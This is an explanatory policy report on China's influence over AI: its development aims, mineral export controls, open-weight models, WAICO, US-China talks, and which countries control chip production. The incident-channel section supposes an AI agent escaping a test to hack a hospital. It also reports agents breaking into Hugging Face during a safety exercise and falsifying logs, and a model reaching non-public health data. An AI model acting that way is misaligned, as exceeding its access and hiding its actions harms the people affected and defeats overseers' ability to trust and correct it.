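Those who believe China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, can cite government plans and company goals. A 2017 state plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The city of Beijing published measures to promote artificial general intelligence in 2023, and the new five-year plan's "extraordinary measures" for chips would help in such a race. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the company's goal in September 2025, with a three-year budget of at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for AI and cloud computing. People in Washington cite this view as a reason not to slow down. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

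The other view is that Beijing mainly wants AI used throughout its economy. At a Politburo session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI development oriented toward applications. AI Plus sets numerical targets for adoption but none for how capable the best model should be. Qian complains that Americans keep mistaking Chinese policy documents for achievements. The spending also fits the adoption view better. Four big Chinese technology companies planned to invest less than a seventh as much in 2026 as five American ones, and the national AI fund is too small to change that.

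China's chip policy is harder to reconcile with a sprint to superintelligence. A government that expected the race to end in two or three years would want every Nvidia H200 it could get and would probably pool them in a few enormous clusters. Beijing has instead pushed its companies toward weaker chips and let dozens of developers compete for them. That suggests either that it doesn't expect superintelligence soon or that it worries more about depending on the United States than about coming second.

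The companies may want something different from the state. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his aim is artificial general intelligence, and he can pursue it without the Politburo sharing that aim as long as officials don't interfere. Industrial adoption also gives developers the revenue they need for larger models. On the evidence so far, the government's main priority is wide use of AI, and it encourages frontier development without paying for most of it. That could change, and the clearest sign would be a sudden concentration of the country's chips under one project.

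### If China restrained its developers and America did not

If Beijing ordered a one-year halt to the training of frontier models, it could enforce the halt inside China, but American development would go on much as before. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American, so a Chinese halt would not directly slow the leading developers.

A halt to AI training in China would most clearly affect open-weight models. If the strongest of them stopped improving, hackers who rely on models they can run themselves would fall further behind the frontier, and defenders would have more time to fix the flaws that newer American models find. The government could achieve most of this without a halt by ordering companies to keep their new weights private. That would meaningfully improve safety, at least until someone elsewhere published an equally good model.

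Customers would notice too. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, according to El Financiero. The San Francisco start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax, a Shanghai company. The models these customers already use would keep working, but American companies would be under less pressure to lower prices.

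A Chinese halt might also make it easier for the United States to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. A year's halt would extend a lead of six to eight months by up to twelve months. But Beijing couldn't make Washington use the extra time to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead was always better.

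### If China caught up

China is unlikely to catch up through its own chip production before 2030. Epoch AI projects that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18 percent of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. To catch up by then, China would need much better training methods or a lot more foreign chips. Talent is another obstacle. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to a study Qian cites. She says pay at leading Chinese laboratories is roughly an eighth of the American level.

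A company that trails the leaders can close part of the gap by distilling better models, but it has none to copy once it reaches the front, so the speed at which it catches up can be a misleading guide to whether it will pull ahead. But one commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it masters EUV lithography and American data centres run short of power.

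If Chinese developers caught up, Beijing's decisions about them would matter about as much as Washington's decisions about American ones. An American limit on frontier training would no longer cover most of the frontier, so slowing the technology down would require both governments to agree. And if Chinese companies kept publishing their weights, defenders would lose the six to eight months they now have before similar abilities become freely available. China's current registration system wouldn't help much, because its assessment was designed to control what chatbots say to the Chinese public. Beijing would have to decide whether to let its companies publish models as capable as any in the world, knowing that nobody could recall a model once it had been downloaded.

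## How does China influence AI in other countries?

People in many countries already run models published by Chinese companies. Beijing also licenses exports of minerals that foreign chip plants and data centres need, has founded an international AI organisation, and negotiates with Washington over AI incidents. Only the mineral licences let Beijing stop a foreign company from doing something, and so far it has used them mainly to bargain.

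### The minerals

China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90 percent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A chip or server contains very little of these metals, but engineers have no good substitute for them in some uses. The same is true of gallium and germanium, which aren't rare earths but also come mostly from China.

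| Material | Use in chips or data centres | Chinese rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power-supply chips, lasers for optical links | Exporters need a licence; ban on sales to the US suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Germanium | Fibre-optic glass, some high-speed chips | Same as gallium |
| Yttrium | Protective coatings inside chip-etching machines | Exporters need a licence |
| Dysprosium, terbium | Heat-resistant magnets for precision motors | Exporters need a licence |
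| Erbium | Signal amplifiers for long fibre-optic cables | Controls suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Lithium-battery materials | Backup power | October 2025 controls suspended until January 10, 2027 |

China's Ministry of Commerce began requiring case-by-case export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. In October it added five more, along with some battery materials and processing equipment. It also claimed authority for the first time over goods made abroad. Under the ministry's Announcement No. 61, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a listed product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value.

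The announcement singled out advanced chips and AI. The ministry would decide case by case whether to approve rare earths for logic chips of 14 nanometres or less, for the most densely layered memory chips, for the machines that make either, and for AI with potential military uses. Practically every AI processor falls within the 14-nanometre limit. Officials could therefore have held up materials for an AI chip plant while approving the same materials for a car factory.

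The rule resembled the American foreign direct product rule, but China would have had more trouble enforcing it. A few grams of a rare earth may pass through a refiner, a magnet maker and several parts suppliers before reaching a chip-making machine, and Chinese officials have no authority over most of those companies. The officials' main threat would have been to stop supplying any company they caught breaking the rule. Buyers would have taken that seriously, since they had almost no other suppliers.

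The rule for foreign-made goods was due to start on December 1, 2025, but Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in South Korea first. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China then paused the October measures for a year. As its own concession, the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one. The truce also covered tariffs and farm purchases, so it is hard to tell exactly what China gained by threatening the mineral supply, but the United States loosened this technology control within weeks of the threat.

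On November 9, 2026, a day before the one-year pause was due to end, the ministry extended it to January 10, 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports a similar two-month extension of the suspension of China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the general licensing requirements remain and that exports to American military users are still forbidden.

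American companies can therefore buy these materials legally if Chinese officials approve the licences. The US government says China has not made rare earths as easy to get as it promised, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. From December 29, China will also require exporters to get permission to sell certain walking and wheeled robots abroad. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article for German investors, cites a Reuters report that restrictions on some AI products will follow.

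Events in November suggest that China's leverage from minerals has limits. On November 16, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, despite the threat of a mineral cutoff. China did not respond with a cutoff, and eight days later it extended its suspension of the gallium ban. A cutoff would have ended a truce that also protects China from tariffs, and would have given foreign refineries a reason to start recovering gallium again.

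China may be trying to slow that kind of replacement. At the end of November, the US government warned companies that new Chinese regulations could create risks for those that seek other suppliers or investigate their supply chains. It said the regulations could also let Chinese officials seize the assets of companies that comply with American sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied that the regulations target no particular country.

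If Beijing refused every licence for chip plants, it could reduce the supply of new AI compute as much as a major American export control would, until the plants rebuilt their stocks from other sources. But it would also disrupt the supply of chips for phones and cars, many of which Chinese factories assemble, because the plants that make Nvidia's processors make those chips too.

### Models that anyone can copy

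China's open-weight models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times by July 2026, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026). That exceeds the world's population, so it can't be a count of users. A company's software may download the same model again each time it starts a new server, and the total presumably includes downloads inside China. Each country's share of downloads is a more useful measure. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that models from Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than those from American developers.

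Some governments use Chinese models. AI Singapore, a state-backed programme that builds models for Southeast Asian languages, released one based on Alibaba's Qwen in late 2025. It had based earlier models on ones from Google and Meta.

Price is a large part of the attraction, as it was for Polsia. A company that runs a model itself pays for chips and electricity instead of a fee for each answer, so it saves the most when it keeps the machines busy. Suppose a rented server costs $10,000 a month and replaces a service that charges $1 per thousand answers. The company would save money only if it needed more than 10 million answers a month.

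China's control over these users depends on where the model runs. If a foreign company sends its questions to servers in China, the Chinese government can demand the data or order the developer to end the service. If the company has downloaded the model, it no longer needs the developer, and the government can only forbid further downloads.

The Chinese government could still withhold the next version of a model from foreign users, and it would have a formal way to do so if the reported restrictions on AI products covered model weights. Companies that had downloaded the current version would then need another supplier to keep up. The threat would be weak as long as American and European developers also published good models, because most customers could switch.

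Published models can also spread the Chinese government's views. CAISI found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Users with enough skill can change this, as the American company Perplexity did when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided. Most users probably won't bother, especially if they want the model for programming.

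The larger effect may be to weaken American power, because a government that keeps a Chinese model in reserve has less to fear from a US threat to cut off its access to American AI services. The government would still need chips to run the model, and American companies design most of those.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The day before, 29 countries had signed its founding agreement, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to KBC (2026), Kenya's public broadcaster. The agreement says WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, should ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair, and serves all humanity.

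An aim that broad doesn't commit members to anything specific. The official accounts of the launch describe no inspections, no limits on training and no penalties for members that ignore the organisation. Of the founders named in those accounts, only China has developers near the frontier, so a binding rule on frontier models would apply mostly to China.

WAICO could be more useful to its members as a source of help. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, which is roughly eight places a year for each country. That could train many of the officials who write a small country's AI rules, but it would hardly affect its supply of engineers. Xi also offered 30 countries the use of MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, and proposed centres for applying AI with groups including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association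 of Southeast Asian Nations.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. His presence gave the organisation some standing but none of the UN's authority.

In November, China worked through a much older body, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum, whose leaders it hosted in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration set out a four-year plan that includes AI governance, according to City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026). APEC's 21 members include the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so they account for far more of the AI supply chain than WAICO's known members do. But APEC works by consensus and its decisions are voluntary, so the declaration doesn't require any member to change its laws.

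### Talks with Washington

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue of 2026 in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue. When Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

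The United States and China use different names for their AI dialogue. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says that both leaders agreed to the term, while China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the difference is probably cosmetic. It could matter if one side later argued that it didn't have to report what an ordinary AI agent had done because the agent was not "super intelligence".

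Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. China's public summary mentioned neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

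Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control". The Chinese account mentions no limit on military systems, so Bessent may have made a shared sentiment sound like a firmer commitment than it was.

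It's also unclear whether the follow-up dialogue took place. The governments had promised to hold one by November, and UDN reported that they had settled on November 27. Three days before that date, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have said since then that the meeting happened or was postponed. The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but that probably doesn't count as the promised exchange between officials. They are due to meet again in Miami on December 14 and 15.

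### What would make the incident channel work?

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and breaks into an American hospital's computers. The company has to notice and tell the Chinese government. Officials there must decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, then reach someone in Washington who understands it. If any of these steps fails, American officials might see only an attack from China.

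Real incidents have made this easier to imagine. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Another OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service.

Paul Triolo told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing reporting rules don't fit this purpose well. California's Senate Bill 53 generally gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Chinese cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, but they seem designed for failures and attacks on the operator's own systems, so they might not clearly cover an AI agent that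 harms someone else's network.

The governments also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before it triggers a warning. If the threshold is too low, officials will get so many warnings that they stop paying attention, and if it is too high, the first warning may come after the damage has happened. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Accidents are a more promising place to start, because a government is unlikely to report its own deliberate attack.

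Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff to respond to alerts. They would have to tell from a log whether a runaway agent or a human hacker was responsible, and know how to stop it. They would also need rules about secrecy, because a useful warning might reveal how a company's model works or where a country's defences are weak. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

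If the channel worked, China could use it to warn Washington promptly about an accident, which could stop the United States from mistaking the accident for an attack. China couldn't use the channel to force an American company to change its model, but the warnings would matter even if the two governments agreed on nothing else about AI.

### A rival order or a set of declarations?

Xi's speeches support the view that China is building a rival order. In Shanghai he urged other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that fits American chip controls. He also presented WAICO as an answer to the developing world's demands. By contrast, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the talks with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue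 and incident channel*. A country that wants a say in international AI rules is thus likely to find Beijing more welcoming than Washington.

China may also influence AI abroad through technical standards. Its market regulator says the country has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*. Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance, and 49 cover uses such as smart cities. Standards are usually voluntary, but governments can require them in the software they buy. The number alone is weak evidence of China's influence, since other countries also help write and approve international standards.

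However, China's foreign policy doesn't seem to break completely with the existing order. Xinhua reported in September that China's foreign ministry still calls the UN the main channel for AI governance, and China has put considerable effort into direct talks with the United States. WAICO has no publicly known power to settle disputes or make developers change their models, so on present evidence its role is mostly declaratory.

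That could change without a new treaty. If WAICO's members started to require the same tests and technical standards when they bought AI, and Chinese models already met them, American companies would have to adapt or lose those customers. For this to happen, the members would need to write the requirements into their own purchasing rules, and China would have to offer them enough benefit to justify the effort.

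## Which governments control the making of AI chips?

The hardest steps in making AI chips take place in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, while China supplies some of the minerals. Nvidia designs its processors in California and sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints them on discs of silicon called wafers. The machines that print the finest patterns come from ASML in the Netherlands, and most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing come from Japan. TSMC then joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of it from South Korea. Each of these countries has a law that lets its government refuse to license exports.

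| Step | Approximate share of world supply | Nearest substitutes | Rough time to replace | Main export law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | Older machines, for some work | Ten years or more | EU Dual-Use Regulation |
| Light-sensitive coatings | Japanese companies, 90% | Small producers in the US, Europe and South Korea | One to three years | Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
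| Coating machines for EUV lines | Tokyo Electron (Japan), nearly 100% | Makers of less advanced machines | Three to five years | Same as above |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, over 90% | Samsung, Intel | Three to five years | Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), most | Intel, Amkor | One to three years | Same as above |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), 80% | Micron (US) | Two to four years | South Korea's Foreign Trade Act |

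The times are rough estimates of how long companies elsewhere would need to match a country's whole output. Those companies would produce their first usable samples sooner.

### Lithography: the Netherlands and Germany

A lithography machine projects a chip's pattern onto a coated wafer. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light in older machines, so it can draw much finer lines in one exposure. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors in a vacuum, and only the German company Zeiss makes mirrors that are smooth enough.

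Germany's government would have trouble using this monopoly. Most goods move between EU countries without a licence, and ASML builds the German mirrors into its machines before they leave the EU, so in practice the Dutch government decides where the mirrors go.

ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV years ago. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

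ASML needs a Dutch licence to send an EUV machine outside the EU, because the machines are on the EU's common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports that the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, June 2026) reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company an EUV machine might be running in China anyway, which ASML denied. The machines weigh around 180 tonnes and need regular attention from ASML's engineers, so it would be hard to run one without the company's knowledge.

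Older machines have been a bigger gap in the controls. The most advanced DUV machines are immersion systems, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. In September 2023, the Dutch government began requiring licences for the better ones, under an EU rule that lets member states add goods to the common list for public security. In January 2024, ASML's executives said they did not expect to get licences that year to sell their most advanced immersion systems to China. Mint's *US-China tech war* reports that they expected this to cut ASML's core equipment sales there by 10 to 15 percent. The Dutch government extended its licensing to two older immersion models in September 2024.

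Chinese companies still bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. By exposing each wafer several times, they can draw finer patterns than a single exposure allows, though this costs more and spoils more chips. Huawei's AI chips depend on this method.

ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview with Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, says China imported about 90 immersion lithography systems a year in 2024–25, nearly two-thirds of those ASML exported. It warns that at this rate China could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. Brown wants to ban these sales. China also needs foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI projects that without it, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, and new lithography machines would take years to relieve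 the shortage.

A ban on new sales would also take time to affect some buyers. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Stopping ASML's maintenance would matter more, because Chinese plants would start to produce fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months. But Chinese engineers might respond by taking the machines apart and copying them.

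The Dutch government prefers to judge licences case by case and opposes a US bill that would force allies to match American restrictions on DUV sales and repairs. ASML earned 33 percent of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said a full ban on repairs could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or about €4.7 billion. That is several times the service revenue that IO+ says people usually cite, so his estimate presumably includes lost machine sales to Chinese customers.

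Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). But he has also cooperated with Washington. In June he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, the same week the Dutch were lobbying against the US bill to curb ASML's sales (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

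### Materials and coating machines: Japan

Chip plants have to coat each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, before a lithography machine can print on it. Four Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist: JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm. A fund backed by the Japanese government bought JSR in 2024, so the government has some influence as an owner as well as through export licences. Japanese companies also make about half of the world's silicon wafers.

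Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export-control list in July 2023, including machines for cleaning, coating and etching wafers. The rule lets companies use simpler permits for exports to 42 countries and territories. China isn't one of them, although the rule doesn't name it.

Japan's controls cover only the more advanced equipment, and Tokyo Electron still made about 40 percent of its sales in China in the year to March 2025. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened economic retaliation if Japan tightened the controls further, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals.

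Japan has also restricted exports to a friendly country. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it began requiring individual licences to sell South Korea three chipmaking materials, including photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers. Samsung and SK Hynix drew on their stocks and looked for other suppliers, and Samsung bought photoresist from a Belgian plant that JSR partly owned. South Korean companies learned to make more of their own hydrogen fluoride. The country's chip plants kept running, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

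This shows that some buyers can adapt faster than market shares suggest, but Japan didn't cut off supply completely. It approved some shipments within weeks, and the Belgian plant depended on Japanese technology. If Japan had refused every licence and stopped its companies from supplying customers through foreign plants, South Korea would have had a much harder time.

### Fabrication and packaging: Taiwan

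Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the world's leading-edge chips, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62 percent. It also estimates that Taiwan's TSMC earns 70 percent of the revenue of foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The two estimates of Taiwan's share probably differ because they are based on different definitions of an advanced chip. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI processors, so the higher estimate is the better guide to Taiwan's share of AI chips.

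Samsung and Intel can also make advanced processors, but moving a design from TSMC to either company usually takes more than a year, because engineers have to adapt the circuits to the new plant's process, test them and fix any problems. Neither company has enough spare capacity to replace TSMC.

New American plants will help only gradually. In *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, Jacobs writes that projects already underway should raise US chip capacity by about half by 2030, but that the country would still make only about 10 percent of the world's chips. Industry executives cited in Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026) say American chips cost over 25 percent more. The Straits Times reports that chips made in the United States still go to Taiwan for packaging, so even with a working plant in Arizona, the United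 States can't yet produce a complete AI chip without Taiwan.

Taiwan's trade ministry can require licences for "strategic high-tech commodities". In June 2025, it added Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and about 600 other entities to its list of restricted buyers. TSMC had already stopped supplying Huawei directly in 2020 because of US rules, though Huawei later got some TSMC-made chips through an intermediary. The listing mattered more for Taiwanese companies that sell materials, equipment and plant-building services, since they now needed their own government's permission to supply the listed entities.

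Taiwan tried using chips as leverage in an unrelated dispute three months later. South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office under pressure from China, and Taiwan announced limits on 47 kinds of chip exports. It suspended them within days, after South Africa asked for talks. South Africa had little to retaliate with and makes few products that need leading-edge chips, so this is weak evidence of how Taiwan would act against a major power.

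### High-bandwidth memory: South Korea

In 2025, the South Korean company SK Hynix sold more than half of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips use. Samsung, also South Korean, and the American company Micron sold nearly all the rest. If South Korea stopped exporting HBM, Micron could keep some AI chip production going, but it would need years to build enough capacity for everyone.

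The South Korean government can license or block HBM exports under its Foreign Trade Act. A separate law requires companies to get approval before they transfer "national core technologies" abroad, including advanced memory technology.

South Korea's two largest export markets are China and the United States. Its companies sell China a lot of ordinary memory, while most of their HBM ends up in processors for American customers. Samsung makes a large share of its storage chips in the Chinese city of Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a large share of its working memory in Wuxi. Both need American equipment there, and at the end of 2025 Washington withdrew their open-ended permission to import it and began requiring yearly approvals.

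The South Korean government has let American controls stop most sales of HBM to China since December 2024, without issuing its own broad ban. This may spare it some of the blame in Beijing. It has reason to be careful, because after South Korea accepted an American missile-defence system in 2017, Chinese authorities closed most of the Chinese supermarkets run by Lotte, the company that had provided land for the system.

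### How quickly would a cutoff reduce AI compute?

A monopoly doesn't always let a country stop chip production quickly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting EUV machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it has, so the ban would limit future growth before it reduced current output. A ban on repairs and spare parts would reduce output sooner. Japan could stop production within months by cutting off all photoresist exports, because photoresist spoils after several months and plants can't stockpile years of it. If Taiwan blocked exports, new AI chips would stop reaching customers almost immediately.

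Any loss of production would matter more because the industry has little spare capacity. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says AI chip production is limiting the growth of compute and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

Epoch AI estimates that the amount of new compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so it doubles about every nine months. If the latest quarter's sales are 1 unit, that growth rate puts sales at 0.8 units the quarter before, 0.63 the quarter before that, and so on. All the quarters up to and including the latest add up to about 4.9 units, which would be the stock of compute at the start of a halt.

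| Quarter | Sales without a halt | Total without a halt | Total with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

After a year-long halt, the world would have 4.9 units of compute instead of 12.2, or about 40 percent as much (1 divided by 2.5). A six-month halt would leave about 63 percent.

The calculation assumes that buyers have no chips waiting in warehouses and that nobody retires old ones. If buyers had stockpiled three months' worth of sales, the world would end the year with about 48 percent. If owners retired a tenth of the starting stock during the year, with or without a halt, the world would end it with about 38 percent. Owners would probably keep old chips longer during a shortage.

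The growth rate matters more. At Stanford HAI's 3.3-fold yearly growth, a one-year halt would leave 30 percent of what there would otherwise have been. That rate is an average since 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023, when Epoch AI says quarterly sales grew about sixfold in a year. The more recent rate is a better guide to the effect of a halt that started now.

Counting only arithmetic speed may also understate the loss. Epoch AI found that the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second figure is higher because it also accounts for memory and communication between chips. If the capacity to run agents kept growing at that rate, a one-year halt would leave the world with only about 22 percent of what it would otherwise have had.

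How quickly compute recovers after the halt depends on the cause. If a government had blocked shipments while plants kept working, chipmakers could ship the stored chips as soon as the ban ended, and compute could return to its trend. If the plants had been idle and then resumed at their old pace, the world's compute would stay a year behind the trend until the plants could expand production faster than before. Recovery would take longer still if the plants were damaged.

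### What would happen if Taiwan's supply stopped?

In an October 2026 study of the wider economic risks of chip supply disruptions, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply shocks. The study used input-output tables to trace chips and model both a Taiwan supply shock and economic decoupling.

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry, at home and abroad. A carmaker might buy no chips from Taiwan but buy brake controllers from a supplier that uses Taiwanese chips. The table lets researchers trace those chips through the controllers to the cars and count indirect dependence as well as direct purchases. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper by Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues, made this kind of analysis more precise by using new data that separate chips from the rest of the electronics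 industry.

These indirect links matter because chips are cheap compared with the products that need them. According to CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, chips account for only 0.3 percent of American GDP but are an input to 12 percent of it. CSIS cites a US government estimate that the 2021 chip shortage cost the American economy $240 billion.

China's greater exposure makes sense because its factories assemble so many of the world's phones, computers and other electronics. But the 2.7 figure isn't a forecast of how much more GDP China would lose, because simple input-output models tend to assume that each industry keeps using the same mix of parts. In a real shortage, manufacturers would reserve chips for their most profitable products and look for replacements.

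Other estimates also show China losing more than the United States, but by a smaller margin. According to Newsmax, a 2022 study for the American chip industry estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 16 percent in China and 11 percent in the United States. Bloomberg Economics modelled a US-China war over Taiwan and estimated first-year losses of 11 percent of Chinese GDP and 6.6 percent of American GDP. Global losses would be about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of world GDP. The company's earlier estimate, described in its *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, combined lost chip supplies with the effects of tariffs and sanctions, so its figures don't measure dependence on chips alone.

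A halt in production at TSMC would probably set back AI in the United States more than in China. The United States has most of the world's AI compute and gets most of its AI chips from TSMC, while US controls already keep many of TSMC's best chips out of China. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict over Taiwan would threaten the future of the American AI industry. A long halt could therefore narrow the American lead in AI even as it did more damage to China's economy than to America's.

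Limits on what China can buy from Taiwan's best chip plants could weaken what people in Taiwan call the "silicon shield", the idea that China won't attack because it needs Taiwanese chips. Lawfare argues that the less China can buy from these plants, the less reason it may have to protect them.

### What happened at Nexperia?

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, not AI processors. But its case shows what can happen when a chip-making country acts directly against a Chinese-owned company.

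Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that the United States put Wingtech on its export blacklist in December 2024 and later warned Dutch officials of further action unless Nexperia replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a Cold War-era law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions because it feared that knowledge and production would leave Europe. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang over claims of mismanagement.

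China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, where the company packages most of the chips it makes in Europe. Honda had to stop making some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. China lifted the block after Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and the Dutch government gave up its control in November as a "show of goodwill".

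Wingtech still didn't get Nexperia back. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) reports that the court's own measures remained in place, with an administrator holding the shares, and that the company had split into rival Chinese and international parts. The Chinese part accused headquarters of cutting off its wafer supply, while headquarters accused the Chinese part of ignoring instructions.

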